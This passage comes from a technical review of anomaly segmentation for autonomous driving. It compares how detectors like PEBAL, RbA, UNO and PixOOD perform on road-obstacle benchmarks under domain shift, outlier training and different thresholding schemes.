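| Largest softmax probability | None | 39.83% | 44.85% |
| Largest logit, standardised for each class | None | 19.64% | 21.52% |
| Extra class | Void pixels | 19.40% | 22.11% |
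| Feature density, several layers | None | 17.43% | 47.15% |
| PEBAL | Pasted COCO objects | 1.73% | 7.58% |
| Outlier head | Pasted ImageNet objects | 0.29% | 19.02% |

The first three detectors do only slightly worse on the real obstacles, so Lost and Found is not much harder for every method. PEBAL's false alarms more than quadruple and the outlier head's rise 65-fold, which suggests that much of their advantage on Static is specific to pasted objects. These ratios exaggerate the change because both detectors' false alarms are near zero on Static. In percentage points, the density-based detector, which never trained on outliers, gets worse by more than either of them.

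The gap between the two sets has since narrowed. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 95.26% and an FPR95 of 0.27% on Static, and an AP of 93.12% and an FPR95 of 0.06% on Lost and Found. These results are probably for the public images, since the paper's comparison gives the RPL baseline the same FPR95 that Liu and colleagues published for those images.

### PEBAL from one test set to the next

PEBAL has results on more of the test sets:

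| Test set | Region scored | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static, hidden | Whole frame | 92.38% | 1.73% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, hidden | Whole frame | 44.17% | 7.58% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, public | Whole frame | 58.81% | 4.76% |
| Lost and Found | Road | 78.29% | 0.81% |
| Road Anomaly, WideResNet38 backbone | Whole frame | 45.10% | 44.58% |
| Road Anomaly, ResNet101 backbone | Whole frame | 62.37% | 28.29% |
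| RoadObstacle21 | Road | 4.98% | 12.68% |

PEBAL scores about 20 points higher on the original Lost and Found than on the public Fishyscapes images, although the obstacles are much the same. The main difference is that only the road counts toward the score in the original.

On Road Anomaly, AP is 17 points higher with a ResNet101 backbone than with WideResNet38. This gap is hard to explain by how well each network labels ordinary streets. Tian and colleagues also tried a second WideResNet38 network, which reached 81.8% mIoU on the usual Cityscapes validation images, against 80.3% for ResNet101, but its AP on Road Anomaly was only 44.41%. Both WideResNet38 networks had first trained on the more varied streets of Vistas, which evidently didn't help enough to close the gap.

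The 4.98% on RoadObstacle21 is the strangest result. Shoeb and colleagues list it alongside these:

| Detector | AP | FPR95 | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 15.72% | 16.60% | 19.72% | 15.93% |
| PEBAL | 4.98% | 12.68% | 29.91% | 7.55% |
| Entropy training on COCO | 85.07% | 0.75% | 47.87% | 62.64% |

PEBAL covers the obstacles better than the softmax score does, but a smaller share of what it flags is obstacle, so its main problem is false alarms. Its low AP also means that many of the highest-scoring pixels are ordinary road.

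PEBAL's original paper has no result on this set, so any explanation is a guess. Obstacle size is an unlikely cause, because the obstacles cover 0.10% of the image on average, compared with 0.08% in Lost and Found NoKnown. The unfamiliar road surfaces are a more likely cause. PEBAL tunes only the last block, so it relies on features that were never adapted, and its large improvement with RPL's side block is consistent with this. A mistake in preparing the benchmark submission would also explain the score.

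### How new the test objects are

Outlier sources contain many of the objects that count as unknown in the test sets. COCO has ten kinds of animal, plus chairs, suitcases and teddy bears. The anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 are largely animals, and the obstacles in RoadObstacle21 include stuffed toys. A high score could therefore mean that a detector recognises types of object it saw in training.

A direct test would be to train a detector on some categories of object and compare its scores on those with its scores on others. Chan and colleagues unintentionally come close to this by splitting their RoadAnomaly21 results by type of object. Their table compares a network that had no outlier training with one trained to produce high-entropy predictions on COCO objects. It leaves out seven images that show both animals and vehicles.

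| Objects in the image | Images | AP, largest softmax probability | AP, entropy training | FPR95, entropy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 59 | 25.2% | 92.2% | 7.2% |
| Vehicles | 23 | 30.2% | 79.0% | 17.8% |
| Other, such as cones and tents | 11 | 26.1% | 51.6% | 18.3% |

Before outlier training, animals were no easier to detect than vehicles or other objects. After it, AP was 67 points higher for animals, 49 for vehicles and about 25 for other objects. This order matches the contents of the COCO images, since the filter for known classes kept animals but removed cars, buses, trucks, trains, motorcycles and bicycles. Training on pasted or foreign objects apparently helps most with objects similar to those in the outlier source, though it also helps with others.

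The test vehicles may also be hard to detect because they include rickshaws and carriages, which look a bit like known classes. The "other" group has only 11 images, and its FPR95 is almost the same as for vehicles. The split still shows that the overall AP of 85.5% owes a lot to animals such as elephants, which drivers are less likely to encounter than lost tyres.

PEBAL still did well on Fishyscapes Static after training on a single COCO class, so categories shared by the training and test objects explain less of the results there than one might expect. How the objects were put into the scene probably matters more than what they are.

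ISSU, a 2025 dataset of Indian roads, contains objects that are harder to find in COCO, such as water tanks, heaps of sand, rope, road barricades and deep potholes. But it also contains animals and fruit, and its published results don't separate object types, so they don't answer the question either.

### Small and distant objects

Detectors are better at finding whole objects when the objects are larger. Chan and colleagues sorted the true components of their two test sets into eight size groups and found that sIoU rose with size. Detectors flagged no pixels at all on many of the smallest obstacles.

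Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, the paper that introduced ISSU, give F1 scores for four size groups. The detectors below trained on Indian streets with pasted outliers:

| Approximate side of the object | RbA | EAM | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 16 pixels | 11.9% | 17.2% | 28.5% |
| 16 to 48 pixels | 32.7% | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| 48 to 112 pixels | 71.4% | 73.7% | 77.8% |
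| Over 112 pixels | 69.9% | 68.2% | 68.3% |

In the earlier camera example, a crate half a metre wide spanned 100 pixels at about 11 metres and 20 pixels at about 57 metres. If the crate were about as tall as it is wide, it would move from the third row to the second over that distance, and RbA's F1 would drop by more than half. The largest objects are slightly harder to detect again, because the detectors often miss parts of them.

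In PEBAL's results, the surroundings seem to matter more than the objects, and object size does not explain the differences between test sets very well. PEBAL reached 78.29% on the small obstacles of Lost and Found but did much worse on Road Anomaly, where the objects are larger. It also did far worse on RoadObstacle21, where the obstacles are about the same size as those in Lost and Found.

### Different roads

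Chan and colleagues also divided RoadObstacle21 by scene, including the night and snowstorm images that they left out of the main results. For the entropy-trained network, the scores were:

| Scene | AP | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gravel road | 98.6% | 88.7% |
| Dark asphalt after rain, with leaves | 96.9% | 71.9% |
| Grey asphalt in villages and forest | 94.8% | 70.2% |
| Brick road | 93.9% | 61.0% |
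| Cracked road surrounded by snow | 77.1% | 42.5% |
| Motorway | 64.3% | 35.1% |
| Sun reflecting off a wet road | 43.2% | 30.6% |
| Asphalt at night | 41.0% | 12.1% |
| Snowstorm | 30.5% | 17.5% |

Gravel roads have the best score in the table, while wet roads cause problems and motorways score low. Chan and colleagues suggest that a gravel or wet road may look different enough from the training images to pass for an anomaly. That could explain the problems on wet roads, but not the results for gravel or for motorways, where the surface is quite ordinary. The obstacles and their distances also differ between scenes, so the surface is not the only thing that changes between rows.

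Another detector could still find obstacles in the worst scenes. It fills in patches of road from their surroundings and compares the result with the photograph. Its AP was 83.1% on the motorway, 51.2% at night and 55.3% in the snowstorm.

### The same Indian streets, with two kinds of training

ISSU allows a cleaner comparison because it has its own training set. Laskar and colleagues can train a detector on either Indian streets or Cityscapes, then test it on the same Indian images. Since the test objects are the same, their size and type can't explain a difference in the scores.

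The training set has 3,436 images without anomalies, and the main test set has 980 images with them. An object counts as an anomaly only if it is on the road or within two metres of it. Scoring excludes things that are absent from Cityscapes but common in India, such as auto-rickshaws.

All five detectors in this table were trained with outlier data. PEBAL here is a version adapted to a mask network, and the scores cover the whole scene. The complete Cityscapes results are in the supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*.

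| Detector | AP, trained in India | FPR95 | AP, trained on Cityscapes | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 79.1% | 3.9% | 56.4% | 80.7% |
| EAM | 76.8% | 4.2% | 54.5% | 95.4% |
| UNO | 71.4% | 3.0% | 55.5% | 93.0% |
| PEBAL, mask network | 64.5% | 4.4% | 48.3% | 64.9% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 32.0% | 66.9% | 37.5% | 79.8% |

For the first four detectors, switching to Cityscapes training lowers AP by 16 to 23 points and raises FPR95 from under 5% to between 65% and 95%. Mask2Anomaly is the exception in AP, but it was already performing badly and used a much smaller backbone than the others.

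Scoring only the road helps with AP but much less with false alarms. On the road alone, RbA's FPR95 still rises from 1.7% to 68.9% when it trains on Cityscapes, and UNO's from 1.2% to 90.8%. The detectors may be flagging unfamiliar streets as unfamiliar objects, but that is probably not the only cause. Indian and European roads look fairly similar, so if it were, scoring only the road should remove most of the problem.

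The cause is partly that the detectors miss some objects. With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal pixels, the Cityscapes versions of RbA and UNO both catch about 79% of the anomaly pixels in the whole scene. Lowering the threshold further catches almost none of the rest at first, because some objects score as low as ordinary scenery, and catching them means flagging most of the image. Domain shift therefore both raises the scores of some normal pixels and lowers those of some anomalies.

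Setting RbA to catch 95% of anomalies can make the label map much less accurate, because it also wrongly flags pixels of known classes. Counting those pixels as errors lowers the mIoU on known classes from 57.5% to 11.9% for the version trained on Cityscapes, but only from 72.9% to 67.8% for the version trained on Indian data.

PixOOD, which uses DINOv2 features and no outlier data, is less sensitive to a change of country. On the road, its AP is 93.1% with training on Indian data and 92.3% with training on Cityscapes, and its FPR95 is 4.3% and 5.1%. Across the whole scene, its AP is only 20.3% and 11.4%, so its robustness is limited to the road.

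Missed objects may also explain an odd difference in RbA's results. In the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, RbA has an FPR95 of 0.08% on RoadObstacle21 and 22.57% on Lost and Found NoKnown. Domain shift should make RoadObstacle21 the harder set, since Lost and Found resembles Cityscapes in camera, light and location and RoadObstacle21 doesn't. The obstacles in the two sets are also in the same size range. Labelling mistakes don't fully explain the difference, because UEM and DenseHybrid have FPR95s of 1.45% and 2.12% on the same Lost and Found images.

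The most likely cause is that RbA treats a few obstacles as part of the road, as the SAM-based detector probably did on the same images. A single missed object can count many times in these images, because one scene appears in 18 nearly identical frames.

### Cameras, light and weather

The second ISSU test set has 1,140 labelled frames from videos shot with a consumer dashcam, which had lower image quality than the cameras used for the training images. Even with training on Indian data, RbA's AP falls from 79.1% on the main test set to 37.7% on these frames, and its FPR95 rises from 3.9% to 29.4%. UNO's FPR95 rises from 3.0% to 89.7%.

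A cheaper camera in the same country thus appears to hurt detection as much as training on images from another continent. The camera comparison is less controlled than the one between training sets, because the videos show different scenes and anomalies cover a smaller share of the pixels (1.2%, against 2.2%).

Laskar and colleagues also separated daylight images from those taken in poor light, rain or fog. These are results on the main test set after Indian training:

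| Detector | AP, daylight | FPR95 | AP, poor conditions | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 79.6% | 3.4% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| EAM | 77.3% | 3.6% | 74.5% | 14.7% |
| PEBAL, mask network | 65.4% | 3.7% | 58.9% | 16.9% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 35.1% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 91.4% |

The table omits UNO because UNO's printed scores for poor conditions are identical to EAM's on all three measures, which is probably a copying error.

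RbA loses only four points of AP, but its FPR95 is more than twenty times as high. Most anomalies still stand out in the dark or the rain, while a minority become almost impossible to separate from the scene. The generated weather in ClimaOoD never raised FPR95 by more than two points, so it seems a much easier test than real bad weather. The real test has only 132 images in poor conditions, and a few large missed objects could greatly affect FPR95. But the detectors had trained on 746 such images, an advantage that a network trained only on Cityscapes would not have.

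### Adapting to each image

Gao, Yan and He (2023) show in *ATTA* that adding artificial smog to an image makes PEBAL's anomaly scores much less reliable. They try to correct for this kind of domain shift while the detector is in use by adjusting the network to each test image, or small batch of images, without labels.

The first stage changes the batch normalisation layers. These layers subtract a mean from each feature and divide by a standard deviation, both normally measured during training. Smog shifts the features, so the stored values no longer fit. Replacing them with values from the test image would correct this, but estimates from one image are unreliable, and the replacement can harm detection on familiar streets.

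ATTA therefore mixes the two. It measures how far the feature statistics of the image are from those of the training data, adds up the differences over all layers, and converts the total into a probability $p$ that the image comes from an unfamiliar domain. The new mean is

$$\hat\mu = p\,\mu_{\text{image}} + (1-p)\,\mu_{\text{train}},$$

and the variance follows the same rule. If a feature has a training mean of 2 and a mean of 5 in a smoggy image with $p = 0.9$, the layer uses 4.7. For a clear image with a mean of 2.3 and $p = 0.1$, it uses 2.03, so almost nothing changes.

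The second stage briefly retrains the network on the image. Earlier methods of this kind make the network more confident everywhere, which also lowers the anomaly scores of real outliers. ATTA first fits two bell curves to the image's anomaly scores, one for inliers and one for outliers. It assigns an outlier probability of 50% to the score where the curves cross, and gives provisional labels to pixels whose scores fall well to either side. Training then makes the network more certain about both groups, with extra weight on the outliers because they are rare. The network returns to its original state before the next image.

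Most frames on a real drive contain no outlier, but the method still fits two curves to their scores. It could then mistake the more unusual parts of an ordinary scene, such as a dark hedge, for outliers and raise their scores further. Retraining on every image also takes time that a moving car may not have.

On RoadObstacle21, Shoeb and colleagues list ATTA with an AP of 76.26%, an FPR95 of 2.81% and a mean F1 of 36.57%, compared with a mean F1 of 5.54% for PEBAL. Gao and colleagues use PEBAL as their main example of a detector to adapt with ATTA. If the ATTA entry is an adapted PEBAL, adaptation raised its AP by about 71 points, which would be strong evidence that domain shift caused PEBAL's failure on this set. Entropy training reaches a higher AP, 85.07%, without adaptation.

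*Generalize or Detect?* (2024) addresses the same confusion during training. It generates images that combine new objects with changes in the appearance of the scene, so the network can learn to flag the objects and ignore the changes. The network needs no retraining on the road, but it can only learn to ignore the kinds of change the generator produces.

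## What pasted outliers add over detectors trained without them

A detector trained on outliers usually differs from its rivals in backbone and scoring method too, so comparing the two shows little about the outliers. Training the same model both ways is more informative. Shoeb and colleagues list such a pair for RbA, which flags pixels that every known class rejects, and they created another with a network built on DINOv2:

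| Model | Outliers in training | Anomaly score | RoadObstacle21 AP | FPR95 | Lost and Found NoKnown AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | None | RbA | 87.85% | 3.33% | not listed | not listed |
| RbA | COCO | RbA | 95.12% | 0.08% | 79.25% | 22.57% |
| DINOv2 network | None | Entropy | 42.73% | 4.27% | 36.87% | 14.86% |
| DINOv2 network | None | Largest logit, negated | 42.73% | 4.26% | 60.19% | 12.88% |
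| DINOv2 network | COCO | Entropy | 81.51% | 0.99% | 85.42% | 1.15% |

When trained with pasted outliers, RbA wrongly flags about a fortieth as much road as it does without them, and its AP rises by seven points. The DINOv2 network starts with a much lower AP and gains much more.

Part of the DINOv2 network's gain on NoKnown comes from starting with entropy, a poor anomaly score. Without outliers, switching to the largest logit already raises AP to 60.19%, so outlier training adds 49 points over entropy but only 25 over the largest logit. On RoadObstacle21, the two scores have the same AP, although their mean F1 differs by almost seven points. One of the APs may be a copying error, which makes the 39-point gain there less certain.

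The journal version of *PixOOD*, by Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025), includes more pairs. The ISSU rows are for detectors trained on Indian streets, and all rows except RoadObstacle21 cover the whole scene:

| Detector | Test set | AP, without → with outliers | FPR95, without → with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | RoadAnomaly21 | 86.13 → 94.46% | 15.94 → 4.60% |
| UNO | RoadAnomaly21 | 96.10 → 96.33% | 2.27 → 1.98% |
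| UNO | RoadObstacle21 | 88.97 → 93.19% | 0.61 → 0.16% |
| EAM | Road Anomaly | 69.42 → 69.54% | 13.37 → 7.72% |
| RbA | ISSU, main set | 75.7 → 79.1% | 73.4 → 3.9% |
| EAM | ISSU, main set | 77.1 → 76.8% | 5.9 → 4.2% |
| PEBAL, mask network | ISSU, main set | 69.9 → 64.5% | 9.2 → 4.4% |

FPR95 falls in every row, but AP hardly changes in three of them and drops by five points for PEBAL. FPR95 depends on the outlier pixels that are hardest to find, so outlier training seems to help most with anomalies that would otherwise score as low as ordinary scenery.

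UNO's small gains probably understate the benefit, because its version "without" outliers still trains on synthetic anomalies, as Vojíř and colleagues point out.

The benefit is less consistent on the ISSU dashcam frames. Outlier training lowers EAM's AP from 45.2% to 38.7% and PEBAL's from 32.4% to 23.6%, but raises RbA's by about one point. PEBAL's FPR95 still falls from 92.6% to 24.7%, while EAM's stays above 90%.

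### PixOOD: a detailed model of each known class

Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2024), in *PixOOD*, introduced a detector that trains on street scenes alone. It scores an image in four steps:

1. A frozen DINOv2 network divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and describes each with 1,024 numbers.
2. A small classifier computes a logit for each known class from that description.
3. PixOOD measures how far the description is from the nearest of up to 1,000 stored examples of the class.
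4. The logit and the distance place the patch on a plane. PixOOD then compares how likely that position is for a known patch and for an outlier.

PixOOD's last step is a likelihood ratio, as in UEM, but PixOOD assumes that the outlier distribution is a very wide bell curve instead of learning it from pasted objects.

A class needs many stored examples because its parts can look very different. Suppose a single number described each patch, with car wheels near 0 and windscreens near 10. The average car patch would be at 5, where there are no car patches. An unfamiliar object at 5 would then look like a typical car. With stored examples at 0 and 10, the same object would be 5 away from the nearest one.

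PixOOD finds the stored examples with a variant of K-means, a standard clustering method. For patches $x_i$ and examples $c_k$ it minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} w_{ik}\left(\frac{d(x_i,c_k)}{\beta_k}+\log\beta_k\right),$$

where $d$ is distance and $\beta_k$ is a radius that adapts to how densely the patches lie around each example. The weights $w_{ik}$ at first share each patch among several nearby examples, then gradually assign it to the closest. K-means squares the distances, which lets a few odd patches pull examples towards them. PixOOD uses plain distances and moves examples that represent too few patches.

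Vojíř and colleagues tested these choices on the road regions of three datasets:

| Version | Mean AP | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability only | 73.93% | 6.93% |
| Distance to nearest example only | 81.10% | 5.65% |
| Both, one average per class | 88.14% | 3.49% |
| Both, 200 examples from a soft version of K-means | 93.01% | 2.26% |
| Both, 200 examples from PixOOD's method | 94.11% | 1.82% |
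| Both, 1,000 examples from PixOOD's method | 94.80% | 1.64% |

Most of the improvement comes from combining the logit with the distance and from storing many examples. The new clustering method adds only about one point of AP.

PixOOD has the highest AP, 85.07%, in the main NoKnown table of the March 2025 survey by Shoeb and colleagues. UEM and RbA, both trained with pasted COCO objects, have 81.04% and 79.25%. But the survey's own DINOv2 network, listed in a separate table, reaches 85.42% after outlier training. It also has a lower FPR95 than PixOOD (1.15% vs. 4.46%) and a higher mean F1 (58.80% vs. 44.41%).

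NFlowJS, which is missing from the survey, does even better, with an AP of 89.28% and an FPR95 of 0.65%. Vojíř and colleagues list it among methods without outlier data, but it trains on artificial outliers from a generative model. Its result therefore shows that outlier photographs are unnecessary on this test, but it doesn't show that training on outliers is unnecessary.

On RoadObstacle21, PixOOD's AP of 88.90% is about a point above RbA's without outliers and six points below RbA's with them.

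These results cover only the road. The version of PixOOD that produced them treats road and pavement as normal and everything else as an outlier, so it also flags buildings and trees. On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, its AP is 93.55% on the road but 9.63% on the whole frame. A unified version that treats all known classes as normal reaches 69.37% on the whole frame, compared with 81.92% for UNO and 82.68% for EAM, both trained with outliers.

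Mixing up the two regions can make PixOOD look better than it is. Mu and colleagues compare PixOOD's 93.55% with their own detector's 77.81%, but their other comparison scores are for the whole frame, so the 77.81% probably is too. If so, their detector beats PixOOD by about eight points over the whole frame.

PixOOD's best result against outlier-trained detectors is on the road region of the ISSU dashcam frames, where it has an AP of 83.1% and an FPR95 of 10.1%. The best AP among the outlier-trained detectors is EAM's 62.1%, with an FPR95 of 96.2%. Vojíř and colleagues note that mask networks miss some thin objects entirely, whereas PixOOD scores each small area separately. The different backbones may also explain part of the gap.

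PixOOD models known classes in such detail that it can mistakenly flag a car that differs from those in its training data. It flags mountains and a convertible's roof, neither of which appears in Cityscapes. It is also slow, taking 4.7 seconds for a two-megapixel image on an NVIDIA A100 graphics card, or 1.2 seconds if it skips a step that enlarges the feature maps.

### Distance to the nearest familiar features

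Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, had already used distances to known features in a simpler way. They store 100,000 feature vectors from the training images and score each location in a new image by its average distance to the three nearest:

$$s(t)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{r\,\in\,N_3(t)}\lVert t-r\rVert$$

Here $t$ is the new feature vector and $N_3(t)$ contains its three nearest stored vectors. If their distances from $t$ are 2, 3 and 4, the score is 3. A second version rescales this score and the free energy to comparable ranges, then adds them.

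The success of this method depends heavily on the encoder, the part of the segmentation network that produces the features. On Road Anomaly, AP was:

| Encoder | Type | Free energy | Nearest neighbours | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 28.58% | 27.81% | 33.55% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 40.04% | 40.89% | 46.74% |
| MiT-B2 | Transformer | 69.62% | 72.59% | 77.92% |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 56.39% | 79.47% | 79.78% |

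None of these networks trained on outliers, yet their AP with the nearest-neighbour score ranges from 28% to 79%. Galesso and colleagues attribute much of transformers' advantage to their attention heads, which process the features in separate groups. Distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, and this grouping may reduce that problem.

The combined score later reached an AP of 85.60% on Road Anomaly, presumably with a larger encoder. That is about the same as the 85.42% of RbA with outlier training, though RbA has a lower FPR95 (6.92% vs. 9.80%). The combined score is much weaker at detecting whole objects. On RoadAnomaly21 its AP is 88.90%, but its mean F1 is 28.12%, compared with 51.87% for RbA with outlier training.

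### Clustering and text prompts

A foundation model is a large network trained on very broad data for use in many tasks. Several recent detectors use such models to avoid outlier training or to improve on it.

The simplest of them, from *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025), uses InternImage, a large convolutional network already fine-tuned to segment Cityscapes. It groups the network's features into five clusters per image and flags a whole cluster if more than 30% of its pixels have a largest logit below 1.5. For example, if 40% of the pixels in a cluster covering a sheep have such low logits, the method flags the entire sheep.

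The method uses no outliers and no text, but its AP on Road Anomaly is only 50.02%, with an FPR95 of 61.55%. Its developers note that it beats PEBAL's 45.10%, but PEBAL uses an older network. Their table also marks PEBAL as training-free, although it trains on pasted outliers. The nearest-neighbour method scores 35 points higher without outliers, so strong features are not enough unless the detector uses them well. Five clusters are also unlikely to isolate a small crate from the road around it.

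Other methods use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text to match pictures with descriptions. VL-Anomaly, from *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (March 2026), trains features of the segmentation network to resemble CLIP's representations of the 19 class names. Pixels on a tree should then be close to the text for "vegetation" even if the tree looks unusual. To score a pixel, it combines three measures of how well each known class fits:

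$$S = 1-\max_c\big(0.7\,S_{\text{network}}+0.2\,S_{\text{text}}+0.1\,S_{\text{image}}\big)$$

The first measure comes from the segmentation network, the second compares local features with the text, and the third compares the whole image with the text. The third has the same value at every pixel, so it cannot locate an object by itself, and adding it lowered AP slightly, from 69.7% to 69.5%.

VL-Anomaly also fine-tunes on COCO outliers, so it is not an alternative to outlier training. The only class names in its text are those of known classes. It builds on Mask2Anomaly, raising AP from 88.7% to 95.1% on RoadAnomaly21 but lowering it from 93.3% to 91.0% on RoadObstacle21.

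Its largest reported gain, from 46.0% to 69.5% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, is doubtful because Rai and colleagues had already reported 69.41% for Mask2Anomaly on the public images. The 46.0% baseline may be a score on the hidden images, since the same table gives PEBAL's scores on those images, or it may come from a weaker rerun. Compared with the earlier result, the text features add only about 0.1 percentage points.

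The method in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* needs no outlier training. It starts from an unmodified Mask2Former and an existing score map from Maskomaly, then looks for holes in the road:

1. It takes the region from the query that usually predicts road and fills in its outline to make a solid polygon.
2. Any gap between the polygon and the predicted road becomes a candidate obstacle.
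3. CLIP compares an image crop of each candidate with 19 prompts such as "a photo of a normal car on the road".
4. If one prompt gets more than 80% of the probability, the candidate's anomaly score becomes 0.05. Otherwise it becomes 0.99.

On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, this raises AP from 17.20% for Maskomaly alone to 67.41%. Adding general prompts that don't name any kind of obstacle, such as "something unusual in a driving scene", raises it to 75.01%. These prompts probably help because they give CLIP an alternative to the 19 known classes, so it is less likely to assign an unfamiliar object more than 80% for one of them.

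This 75.01% is the highest AP in the paper's comparison, which leaves out EAM and UNO. The method also relies on particular Mask2Former queries that its developers, and those of Maskomaly, found to respond to roads or anomalies. Another trained copy of the network could use different queries for these, so someone would have to identify them again, probably using images that contain anomalies.

The table compares these detectors with UNO. The scores are for the whole frame on public images:

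| Detector | Outliers in training | Text prompts | Road Anomaly AP | FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternImage clusters | None | None | 50.02% | 61.55% | – | – |
| Nearest neighbours and free energy | None | None | 85.60% | 9.80% | – | – |
| PixOOD, unified | None | None | 84.13% | 10.93% | 69.37% | 4.84% |
| Road polygon | None | Known classes | 75.28% | 28.89% | 67.41% | 11.20% |
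| Road polygon | None | Known classes and general anomaly prompts | 75.56% | 28.89% | 75.01% | 11.20% |
| VL-Anomaly | COCO | Known classes | 79.2% | 12.9% | 69.5% | 8.4% |
| UNO | ADE20K | None | 88.52% | 7.39% | 81.92% | 1.29% |

UNO leads in every column, though only by about three points of AP on Road Anomaly. Its clearest advantage is on small obstacles, where its FPR95 is about a quarter of PixOOD's.

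### Whether an exposed object is still unknown

Some researchers reject outlier training on principle. Vojíř and colleagues argue that using COCO objects as stand-ins for anomalies assumes what anomalies will look like, which contradicts the meaning of "anomaly". Galesso and colleagues focus their comparison on methods without outlier exposure because, they say, exposed data is no longer completely unknown.

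Shoeb and colleagues raise the same question in terms of uncertainty. A network's prediction may be uncertain because the training data contained nothing like the object, or because the image is ambiguous. If the network is trained to spread its probability evenly across classes for pasted sheep, its uncertainty about a real sheep is a learned response and no longer a sign of missing knowledge. They also ask whether too much exposure to outliers could make a network worse at separating them from normal pixels.

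The objection is strongest when a test contains the same kinds of object as the outlier source. If a detector was trained with COCO sheep as outliers, flagging a sheep on the road doesn't show that it can detect unknown objects. The objection is weaker for a lost pallet, which is not a COCO class. Chan and colleagues' results for cones and tents also suggest that some of the benefit extends beyond the categories in the outlier source.

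*RbA* describes detectors trained without outlier supervision as inherently limited in their ability to separate inliers from outliers. Comparisons of the same model trained with and without outliers support this, especially on FPR95. In these comparisons, the DINOv2 network improved greatly with outliers even though it already had strong features, which counts against the view that large-scale pretraining makes pasting unnecessary.

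PixOOD weakens that reply because, with DINOv2 features and no training on outliers, it comes within half a point of the outlier-trained network's AP on NoKnown. Modelling the known classes more carefully can therefore provide much of what that network learned from outliers. However, the outlier-trained network still raises about a quarter as many false alarms as PixOOD at the 95% catch rate.

Unusual objects aren't completely new to detectors trained without outliers either. Galesso and colleagues start their encoders from weights pretrained on ImageNet, the dataset from which Bevandić and colleagues cut their pasted outliers. DINOv2 and CLIP were trained on far larger collections, which almost certainly include sheep, tyres and pallets, and CLIP's training also included text describing many of its images. RbA, EAM and UNO use pretrained backbones too, so pretraining is common to both groups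 of detectors.

Pretraining does differ from outlier exposure in that it doesn't label sheep as anomalies. The network learns features that distinguish sheep from other things, but the detector has to learn from street scenes alone that sheep don't belong there. This is harder than recognising objects labelled as outliers, but easier than detecting something absent from all earlier training. With collections of this size, researchers can rarely show that a test object was absent from all of it.

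## Turning an anomaly map into an alarm

An anomaly map gives every pixel a score, but a car's software has to determine whether something is in the car's path. To do this, it has to set a threshold, group the pixels above it into objects, discard those that are probably false detections and track the rest over several frames. The car can then brake, steer around the object or hand control to a driver. Most research on pasted outliers stops at the map, so there is much less evidence about these later steps.

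### Choosing a threshold

A low threshold catches more obstacles but also flags more ordinary road. Chan and colleagues counted false detections and missed objects on the Lost and Found test images, before and after entropy training on COCO. Each cell below gives the two counts in that order. The meta-classifier is a small extra model that discards detections it classifies as false.

| Entropy threshold | Original network | Original, with meta-classifier | Outlier-trained network | Outlier-trained, with meta-classifier |
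|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7,349 / 218 | 412 / 302 | 8,068 / 191 | 290 / 308 |
| 0.4 | 3,214 / 377 | 280 / 435 | 4,035 / 289 | 251 / 359 |
| 0.5 | 809 / 662 | 94 / 686 | 1,215 / 415 | 145 / 447 |
| 0.6 | 158 / 1,084 | 26 / 1,093 | 327 / 613 | 49 / 619 |
| 0.7 | 10 / 1,511 | 3 / 1,512 | 135 / 879 | 21 / 881 |

The original network makes the fewest errors at a threshold of 0.6, with 158 false detections and 1,084 missed objects, or 1,242 in total. At 0.3 it misses only 218 objects but makes about six false detections per frame.

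Adding the two counts treats a missed crate and a flagged shadow as equally bad. If a miss counted ten times as much as a false detection, the original network's best threshold would be 0.4 instead of 0.6. Developers therefore need to decide how much weight to give each kind of error before choosing a threshold.

Developers also need data to set the threshold, and labelled images of real obstacles are scarce. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a robotics paper, sets its threshold from familiar data alone, using a method called conformal prediction. To apply this method to a car, developers could record the highest anomaly score on the road in each of 999 ordinary frames, sort the scores from low to high and use the 990th as the threshold. A new ordinary frame would then have at most a 1% chance of exceeding it.

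At 25 frames per second, the guaranteed 1% false-alarm rate still allows one false alarm every four seconds on average. The guarantee also holds only if new frames come from the same conditions as the calibration frames, so one calibrated in clear weather could fail in snow. It doesn't limit how many obstacles the detector misses, because the calibration frames contain no obstacles.

### Discarding false detections

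Chan and colleagues' meta-classifier judges whole groups of touching flagged pixels. For each group it computes a list of measurements $m_j$ from the network's class probabilities, including the entropy, how close the two highest probabilities are, and how much such values vary within the group. It also measures the group's shape. A crate of 30 by 30 pixels has 784 interior pixels and 116 edge pixels, while a thin strip of uncertainty along a kerb is nearly all edge. Logistic regression then turns the measurements into a probability that the group is a real obstacle:

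$$p_{\text{real}} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j m_j\Big)$$

The weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ come from training on detections labeled as real or false. A detection counts as real if it overlaps an obstacle by even one pixel. After outlier training, entropy is the most influential measurement.

With outlier training, the meta-classifier and a threshold of 0.3, Chan and colleagues reduced total errors from 1,242 to 598 and missed objects from 1,084 to 308. But most of this improvement doesn't require outlier training. At the same threshold, the original network with the meta-classifier made 714 errors and missed 302 objects, six fewer than the outlier-trained network. The meta-classifier makes a low threshold usable by removing most of the false detections it produces.

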